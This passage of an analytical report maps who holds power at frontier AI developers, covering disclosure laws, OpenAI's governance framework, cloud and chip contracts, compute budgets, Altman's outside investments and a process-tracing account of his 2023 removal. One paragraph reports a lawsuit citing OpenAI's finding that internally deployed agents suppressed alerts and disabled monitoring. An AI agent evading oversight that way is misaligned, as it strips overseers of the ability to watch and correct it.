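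Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this. They expect people to game any number as soon as it matters, and they do not treat the count of stops as a score. They would judge the process rather than the outcome. Reviewers would check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would then be defensible. They would also keep the names of people who raised objections out of the public record, so that junior staff could speak up safely. They admit that this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

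The paper's answer depends on a reviewer who can tell a careful decision from one that is only well documented. No such reviewer exists yet, and the developers control most of the evidence one would need. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Even so, the paper's easiest proposal to carry out would greatly help anyone mapping who holds power at these developers. Each developer would publish a chart showing who can stop a training run or a release, who can override that person, and which body must be told.

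### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which Stelling and colleagues note must cover internal deployment. The developer must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow its procedures, and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains similar duties.

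The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to allocate responsibility for overseeing, managing and independently checking the most serious risks, and to send their framework to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. Companies don't have to sign, and Meta refused to in 2025, but signing is one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

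OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to satisfy both a Californian law and a European code. It makes the subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the law and another subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for the code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Regulators can use this to decide whom to fine, but readers have to go back to the 2025 framework to find out who approves a release. The 2026 framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around the controls on it.

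OpenAI's framework is more informative about who can change the rules. The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and several other executives can propose changes, while the legal department manages the process and decides which updates are needed. Major updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days, so a researcher can at least date each change.

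Published promises can also be used against a company in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited OpenAI's report that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal records of who approved the work. None of the disclosure laws requires OpenAI to publish those records.

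## Money, computing power and personal ties

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, often from cloud providers that also own shares in the two developers, resell their models and build rival ones. The published safety frameworks do not list cloud providers among those who approve a release, so these suppliers belong in the "depends on" column of a decision map. The evidence about them comes mainly from contracts and accounts.

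### What cloud companies get for their money

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two US agencies that enforce competition law, can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, and published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

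In return for their investments, the cloud companies received shares in the developers and a claim on some of their revenue. Some also received rights over decisions. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, which gives the cloud company some influence over when models are released. Someone who read only charters and safety frameworks would miss that restriction.

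The partners also learned much about the developers. One cloud company saw the developer's weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership, the two companies exchanged employees, whom one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a formal right is worth more to someone who is well informed, so a right to be consulted may be worth more to a company that has engineers inside the developer.

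The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, an arrangement FTC staff call "circular spending". The internal documents suggest that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One cloud company had publicly maintained that separate teams decided on the two.

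These documents are better evidence than press releases because the companies wrote them for their own use. The published version omits many names and figures to protect business secrets, so readers often can't tell which company held which right. The documents also stop in September 2024, and the companies have renegotiated since.

### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. It loosened that hold in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms in April:

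| Subject | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Where OpenAI's products appear | First on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to; OpenAI may also sell them on any other cloud |
| OpenAI's technology | Microsoft may use the models and products until 2032, but no longer exclusively |
| Revenue | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays OpenAI none |

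Microsoft previously had an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*). OpenAI can now also reach customers through Amazon or Google, so it depends less on Microsoft for sales. Microsoft still has some influence over the timing of launches, because products normally appear on Azure first. But it cannot veto a launch, since OpenAI can launch elsewhere if Microsoft declines to support a product.

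The licence makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's researchers. In November 2023, during OpenAI's crisis over its chief executive, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. He was talking about technology, but Microsoft would find it much harder to replace OpenAI as a customer.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

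Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares without ordinary votes, so they have little formal control, but they also sell its models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through the two companies, up from 11% in 2023. They kept about 16 cents of each dollar as fees. They were also responsible for collecting 60% of the money customers owed Anthropic at the end of the year.

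Anthropic warned investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power. The cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and they might use this information when deciding how many chips to give it or how hard to sell its models. The warning does not show that any of them has done so. Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

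Chip suppliers invest in their customers too. Fortune (2026) lists Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, among Anthropic's backers. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page on an investor-research site, Nvidia promised in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Microsoft has since risen to $44.9 billion, about nine times the most Microsoft promised to invest.

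The public prospectus describes Anthropic's main computing contracts, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) explains how Anthropic could exit each one. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Only on default |
| Google and others (TPUs for 2028 to 2031) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Not stated |
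| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
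| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda does not secure its site in time |
| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

These amounts add up to between $782 billion and $807 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* gives the same upper figure, from a New York Times tally. Anthropic's October prospectus left the total blank, so neither number comes from the company. The Tech Portal published a figure of $895.4 billion after the shares began trading. That figure may include later contracts, or deals that the prospectus mentioned without describing.

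"Commitments" is a loose word for this total. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that some agreements are conditional and that the final bill could be lower. Anthropic has little ability to leave its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which come to about $431 billion, a little over half of the total.

The total also understates how much Anthropic may come to rely on SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok. SpaceXAI accounts for about 15% of the total, but its contract is short, and at full delivery Anthropic would pay it about $3.1 billion a month. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated amounts would cost $103 billion a year at full delivery. SpaceXAI would receive 36% of that.

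Either side can end the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice after the initial periods. Anthropic can therefore stop paying quickly if its sales disappoint, but SpaceXAI, a competitor, could also take away a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity within three months.

### Who buys from Anthropic

Customers can also have power over a developer. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers brought in roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and, according to thezvi, $16.8 billion in the third quarter. On those figures, the five customers paid Anthropic about $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average.

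The draft prospectus that Reuters saw shows that two customers each brought in 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Their combined share was almost as large as that of five companies in 2026. Anthropic's revenue therefore seems to have become less dependent on its largest buyers, although neither filing names them and they may not be the same companies.

Many large customers have no long-term contract and could reduce their spending at any time. One that threatened to leave might persuade Anthropic to release a model earlier or refuse fewer requests. Outsiders can't put such a customer on a decision map without knowing who it is. The five customers may include Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since the cloud companies both buy from Anthropic and sell on its behalf. Adding the five customers' 25% to the 47% sold through Amazon and Google could therefore count the same money twice.

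### Measuring dependence in both directions

Emerson's theory makes power the other side of dependence. A rough way to measure dependence between two companies is:

Dependence of A on B = share of A's supplies or sales that B provides × fraction of that share A could not replace within a year

A year is a reasonable period because switching cloud providers takes time. FTC staff found that OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019 and that its public code suggests it was still moving 17 months later. Developers also adapt their software to particular chips. Amazon's own AI chips, for example, are available only through Amazon's cloud, so a developer that had adapted its code to them would have to rewrite some of it to leave.

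Anthropic's $114.5 billion contract with Google, spread evenly over its term, costs Anthropic about $15.8 billion a year, which is 15% of the $103 billion for the five largest contracts. Google would receive about $3.9 billion a quarter, or about 13% of Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Infobae put at $30.7 billion. Judging by these shares alone, the two companies rely on each other almost equally.

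We can only guess what fraction each company could not replace, and it depends on the market. When chips are scarce, we assume that Anthropic could replace only a fifth of Google's capacity within a year, while Google could easily rent that capacity to others and would lose a fifth of the income. When chips are plentiful, we assume that Anthropic could replace four fifths of the capacity and Google would lose four fifths of the income.

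| | Share | Dependence when chips are scarce | Dependence when chips are plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Google | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Google on Anthropic | 13% | 3% | 10% |

Chips were scarce in 2026, and Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded what it could serve. This shortage favours Google. One cloud company in the FTC study wrote that it would at least recover what it had spent on equipment for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. That assumes the capacity is still wanted, but if demand for AI fell sharply, the other likely customers would have spare chips too.

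Anthropic would then still owe Google the minimum payments, whether or not it used the chips, but Google could collect them only if Anthropic was able to pay. If Anthropic got into serious trouble, Google could be left with idle buildings, unpaid bills and Anthropic shares that had lost much of their value. Google might then have to offer easier terms to keep Anthropic in business.

The calculation doesn't account for the timing of payments, which will probably start low and rise as Google delivers the chips, or for growth in Google Cloud's revenue. It also leaves out Anthropic's smaller contracts, which would lower the 15% figure slightly. The larger omission is the TPUs that Anthropic gets through Broadcom and other suppliers. Those TPUs and Google's own contract together make up just over half of the $782–807 billion tally, so Anthropic depends far more on Google's chip designs than on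 Google's cloud.

Microsoft may be more closely tied to OpenAI than Google is to Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or 11%, of Microsoft's total revenue of $92.3 billion. At the end of September, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions, which Infobae notes is not additional revenue. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which had fallen from about 27% to 24%, would be worth $300 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in early December. If Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off, it would put the revenue, the repayment of the debt and the value of its stake at risk.

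Microsoft can get its way without such a large threat, though. It could deliver a data centre a few weeks late or give another customer priority, and OpenAI might find it hard to prove why. Outsiders can't do the other half of the calculation, how much OpenAI depends on Microsoft, until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, because they don't know how much computing power OpenAI buys from other suppliers.

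### Computing power as a budget

Contracts determine how many chips a developer has, and its leaders divide them among the teams. A manager can end a line of research by turning down the researchers' requests for chips, without formally cancelling it.

Anthropic's accounts give an unusual view of the overall result. Tom's Hardware estimates how the company divided its spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of each year:

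| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share of Anthropic's computing that went to training, research and internal use rose from about half to two thirds. Anthropic was turning away demand during this time, so its leaders were giving up sales to keep chips for research. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in an average of nearly seven dollars of revenue. An extra dollar would probably have brought in less, but the lost revenue was still large.

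thezvi offers an explanation, reading the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. On that view the research budget is the core of the business. The accounts cannot show how much of it went to making models safer and how much to making them more capable. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, so in a row for this decision every column except "depends on" would be blank.

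OpenAI made the best-known attempt to fix a team's share of computing power in advance. In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would lead it. OpenAI promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

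OpenAI promised the team much less than a fifth of its computing power, though people often remember the pledge that way. Suppose the company had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and 300 a year later. If the team could use 20 units throughout the four years, it would have had under 7% of the total by the second year. If the 20 units had to be spread across all four years, it would have had 5 units a year, or less than 2% of the total by the second year.

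The team apparently did not get even the computing power it expected. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, relying on about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20%. The company had also not settled how to calculate the figure. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. In reply to Leike, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

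Leike led the team and complained under his own name, which is good evidence that the team was short of chips. Outsiders still don't know how short, because OpenAI did not publish what the team received. A verifiable promise would specify an amount of computing power per quarter and who had to explain any shortfall.

Leaders allocate people as well as chips. In late 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to pause other projects and work on improving ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint. The order suggests that he could change many teams' priorities at short notice. Anyone mapping power there would want to know which teams kept their people and chips.

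### Measuring links between people

Some of the ties between companies are personal. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft later had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024.

People's past jobs also create ties between companies, and these ties do not appear in a charter. The FTC staff describe three deals from 2024 in which a cloud company recruited the head of an AI start-up. Microsoft put the chief executive of Inflection in charge of its AI division, and Amazon put the head of Adept in charge of one of its AI units. Google brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to found Character.AI, and made him one of three people leading work on Gemini. Someone in Shazeer's position may have useful contacts at both companies.

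Network analysis offers two simple ways to measure a person's position among such links. Degree centrality is the number of people to whom someone has a direct link. Betweenness centrality measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others:

Betweenness of v = sum over all pairs s and t of σ<sub>st</sub>(v) ÷ σ<sub>st</sub>

Here σ<sub>st</sub> is the number of shortest routes between s and t, and σ<sub>st</sub>(v) is the number of those that pass through v. If two people are connected by two shortest routes, someone on only one of those routes scores a half for that pair.

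In an invented example, Ada and Bram are directors of an AI developer, and Chloe is its chief executive. All three know each other. Chloe also knows Dev, an investor, and Dev knows Erin, who runs a chip supplier.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 0 |
| Bram | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 3 |
| Erin | 1 | 0 |

Dev has the same degree as Ada and Bram, but all three people at the developer can reach Erin only through him, so his betweenness is 3. If chips ran short, he could choose which messages to pass on and ask for something in return. A mapper with time for only two interviews might therefore pick Chloe and Dev.

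Suppose the mapper then learns that Ada and Erin used to work together. Adding this link cuts Dev's betweenness from 3 to 0.5. He is now on a shortest route only between Chloe and Erin, and a route through Ada is just as short. Outsiders will usually miss some friendships and past working relationships, so they should check whether a plausible missing link would change their ranking.

Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston applied the same kind of analysis to ownership across the world economy in *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011). They started with 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database and traced who owned them, which produced a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders with a million ownership links.

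The three researchers then estimated how much control each shareholder could have through chains of ownership. If A owns 60% of B and B owns 60% of C, A is entitled to only 36% of C's profits, but it can direct B's vote and so decide what C does. Adding up such chains, they found that 737 shareholders could together control 80% of the value of all the multinationals. A core of 147 companies, most of them financial firms, held almost 40% of the control and owned most of one another's shares.

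Critics usually object that an ownership link does not prove influence. Many of the largest shareholders were banks and fund managers that held shares for clients. They might rarely oppose a company's managers, and there was little evidence that the 147 acted together. The study measured the control that owners could have if they used their votes, so it is useful for choosing whom to investigate but is weak evidence of who made decisions.

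A map of AI developers based on ownership would overstate Google's formal power at Anthropic if it treated every share as a vote. It would also leave out the computing contracts, which probably give Google more influence than its shares do.

### Sam Altman's outside investments

Altman's business interests are a better test of personal ties, because people have described both his holdings and what he did with them. He has stakes in many start-ups but no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024. Boards of listed companies generally prevent chief executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures and pay them in the company's own shares, so that they gain when the company does well. Altman may gain more from a deal that helps one of his other companies than from OpenAI doing well.

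The clearest example in the investigation carried by Mint concerns Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021. He proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Investors had valued it at $5.4 billion a year earlier, so the deal would have greatly increased the value of his stake on paper. Some staff doubted that Helion's technology would work. Others avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared a court might read their messages.

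OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but agreed to a contract that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion used this contract to attract other investors. Thrive Capital, which also invests in OpenAI, was set to lead a smaller round at $15 billion. Earlier, while the Japanese group SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman had asked SoftBank to invest in Helion, and it did.

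Altman also sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he has a stake through his family office. By December 2025, people close to OpenAI were describing the talks about backing the company as inactive, although discussions of a launch agreement continued in 2026. OpenAI did invest in Merge Labs, which is developing ways to connect brains to computers. Altman helped start Merge and sits on its board, but his spokesperson told the newspaper that he owns no shares in it.

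OpenAI says in its defence that it has rules for such conflicts. After Altman returned in 2023, a new board made its audit committee responsible for reviewing conflicts and strengthened the company's policy on them, though it never published the details. Altman withdrew from OpenAI's decisions about Helion and left Helion's board in 2026, as the two companies began to explore working together on a large scale. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told the newspaper that he sees every day why Altman is "so uniquely qualified" to lead the company, but his quoted statement does not mention the investments.

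The safeguards seem to have had some effect, since the chief executive asked for half a billion dollars and was refused. But withdrawing from a decision restrains him less when he proposed the deal, because the staff who assess it still work for him and know what he wants. The electricity contract may have been a sensible purchase for a company that needs enormous amounts of power, or it may have been partly a consolation for its chief executive.

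Most of this account comes from unnamed people, and readers cannot tell how many had first-hand knowledge. A decision map could list Altman under "proposes" for the Helion investment, with the newspaper's account as the evidence and no grade yet. The "can block" column is harder to fill in because the account does not identify who at OpenAI turned him down.

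## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night, it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. The nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI at the time and had a clear right to choose its chief executive, so anyone mapping power from the founding documents would have concluded that the board fully controlled that decision.

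There are three common explanations for why the dismissal failed. The first is that the board never had real authority. The second is that it had authority but wasted it by preparing badly and giving no proper reasons. The third is that employees and Microsoft together held a veto, because the staff could threaten to leave and Microsoft could hire them. Outsiders can test these explanations unusually well because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, later made private messages and sworn testimony public.

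### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method from political science for explaining a single event. For each possible explanation, the researcher writes down what the record should contain if it is true, then checks the record. The predictions come first because people who already have a favourite explanation can make almost any fact fit it.

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described several kinds of test for explanations, two of which are useful here. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" can be ruled out. For example, if a threat from the staff made the board give way, the threat must have come first. Passing this test does not prove the explanation, since many other things also happened before the board gave way. A "smoking gun" is a finding that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as a message in which a director said at the time that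 the threat had changed their vote. The lack of such a message is only weak evidence against the explanation, because few people write them.

Both tests depend on how likely a finding would be under each explanation:

Strength of a finding = P(finding | explanation A) ÷ P(finding | explanation B)

Suppose a hurried dismissal is 90% likely if poor preparation decided the outcome, and 60% likely if the staff's threat did. The first probability is 1.5 times the second, so a researcher who started with even odds should move only to 3 to 2 in favor of poor preparation after learning that the board hurried. A finding that is 80% likely under one explanation and 10% likely under the other would move even odds to 8 to 1. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such probabilities for a boardroom quarrel, but estimating them makes researchers ask whether they would have found the same evidence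 if their explanation were wrong.

| Explanation | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The board lacked real authority | Officers ignore the dismissal or keep taking orders from Altman | Officers carry out the board's decisions |
| The board had authority but used it badly | A hurried process, no detailed reasons, and opponents who did not know the reasons | People who knew the reasons and still wanted Altman back |
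| Employees and Microsoft held a veto | The board gives way after a threat to leave, and directors name the threat as their reason | The board gives way before any threat, or for another reason |

The second and third explanations can both be partly true. If the board had prepared well and explained itself, Altman would have stayed out according to the second explanation, but the staff would still have brought him back according to the third.

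### The events, day by day

On Friday 17 November, the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The bylaws allowed a majority to remove any director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so Sutskever or any one of the independent directors could have prevented Altman's removal by refusing to sign.

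Altman learned of the decision minutes before it took effect. In its announcement that day, OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Three senior researchers resigned as well.

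On **Saturday 18 November**, investors began pressing for Altman's return. The Verge, a technology news site, citing unnamed sources, reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and bring him back, but had then let a deadline pass.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's Satya Nadella mediating. Several executives wanted a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch.

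On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. OpenAI's staff then circulated a letter warning that they might resign and join that group unless all the directors stepped down and the two men returned. Early press reports counted around 500 signatures, and the total eventually reached 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in Altman's dismissal.

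The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, and the crisis put the sale at risk. It went ahead after Altman returned.

The two sides reached a settlement late in the evening of Tuesday 21 November, California time, so some accounts date it to 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board, with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other members. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their places on the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

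### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

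The lawyers who conducted the review also concluded that the old board's statement of 17 November accurately described the directors' decision and their reasons for it. That means the directors really did think Altman had not been candid, though it doesn't establish whether they were right.

*Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (OODA Loop, 2024) noted in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board, that OpenAI had published only the summary of WilmerHale's investigation. Two years later, The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had never produced a written report, so outsiders cannot check who supported which finding. Toner and McCauley responded to the summary in a joint statement, carried by Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough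 oversight should be unacceptable".

McCauley later questioned whether Taylor was independent. Altman had recommended Taylor for the board before the crisis, and she recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor had mentioned long-standing connections to Altman. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

### What people swore to

Toner gave her side in a podcast interview in May 2024 and repeated much of it in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken by lawyers before a trial. Unlike a podcast guest, a witness in a deposition can be prosecuted for lying and questioned by the other side's lawyers. Reports from unnamed people are harder to use than either account, because readers can't tell what the source saw or stood to gain.

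A court unsealed parts of several depositions in early 2026. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts in which McCauley confirmed six incidents that had influenced the board:

- Altman had delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that a safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4, which they came to believe was untrue.
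- He had not told them that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a joint safety review.
- He had not told them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.
- He had falsely claimed that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of another model, GPT-4 Turbo.

At least three of these are about safety reviews, which seems to contradict the law firm's finding that safety was not the reason. Both could be true if the directors worried less about what a particular model might do than about whether Altman was telling them the truth about the reviews. Toner's account fits this reading. At the trial she described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, and said she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

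The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, is the fullest account of how the dismissal came about. In it, Sutskever describes a 52-page memo that he wrote after the independent directors asked him for evidence. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

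He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The opportunity might not have lasted, because adding two directors loyal to Altman would have brought the board to eight, and four votes would no longer have been a majority. Toner testified that the directors were then deadlocked over whom to add, and that Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. The candidates with expertise in AI safety included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board almost three years later.

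Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, a start-up investor Altman once ran. Murati had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with him. Sutskever also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

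McCauley based her belief about GPT-4 Turbo on screenshots, and Sutskever got his screenshots from Murati. If these were the same screenshots, a mapper should count the two directors as one source on that incident, even though both spoke under oath. Murati's own testimony is better evidence of how Altman treated his executives, because she was there. In a recording played to the jury in May 2026, she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

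Altman denied the central charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," blamed misunderstandings, and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. The witnesses also had their own interests. Sutskever estimated at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that the company was probably paying his legal fees. Those interests would normally lead him to favour OpenAI, which makes his criticism of its chief executive a little more credible. But he had also led the effort to dismiss Altman and had reason to justify it.

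In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he had helped to fund, and asked the court to remove both men from their posts. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that a jury in Oakland decided on 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes, that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it, and Musk said he would appeal. *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duties. The exhibits and testimony are therefore much more useful than the verdict for reconstructing Altman's dismissal.

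### Did the board lack real authority?

OpenAI's officers carried out the board's decisions. The board removed Altman on the Friday and replaced him with Murati, then two days later gave the job to Shear, although several executives wanted Altman back. If the board had had no authority over the post, its orders would have failed at once. The simple form of the first explanation, that the board lacked this authority, therefore fails its hoop test.

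Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority helps explain why the directors acted. The board had formal authority over releases but little real authority, because the directors did not know about the release of ChatGPT in time to review it and relied on Altman for information about safety reviews. The board gave this reason when it announced the dismissal, saying that Altman's lack of candour hindered its "ability to exercise its responsibilities". A decision map should have one row for releases, over which the board had little control, and another for the choice of chief executive, where the board could dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last.

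### Did the board waste its authority?

Plenty of evidence suggests that the board prepared badly. The law firm found that the board had acted hurriedly, without warning important parties, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", which suggests that nobody had planned for a revolt.

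The directors also had a detailed written case and published almost none of it. They may have avoided consulting the staff or Microsoft beforehand because doing so could have alerted Altman while he still had time to win over one of the four votes. They may have withheld the memo afterwards because publishing it would have exposed Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and invited people to check claims that Sutskever had not checked himself.

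But the board's hurry and silence do little to separate the two explanations, because under the veto explanation the board feared a revolt and would probably also have acted fast and in secret. A better test is what people did when they already knew the board's reasons. Sutskever had written the memo and Murati had supplied most of its evidence, so neither needed an explanation from the board, yet both signed the staff letter.

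Sutskever told the lawyers under oath that he had changed sides "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." His testimony is the closest the record comes to direct proof of the third explanation. It is weaker evidence than a message from the time would be, since he gave it almost two years later, and it covers only one of the four directors. The publicly posted transcript breaks off just after a lawyer asks him why the board as a whole gave way.

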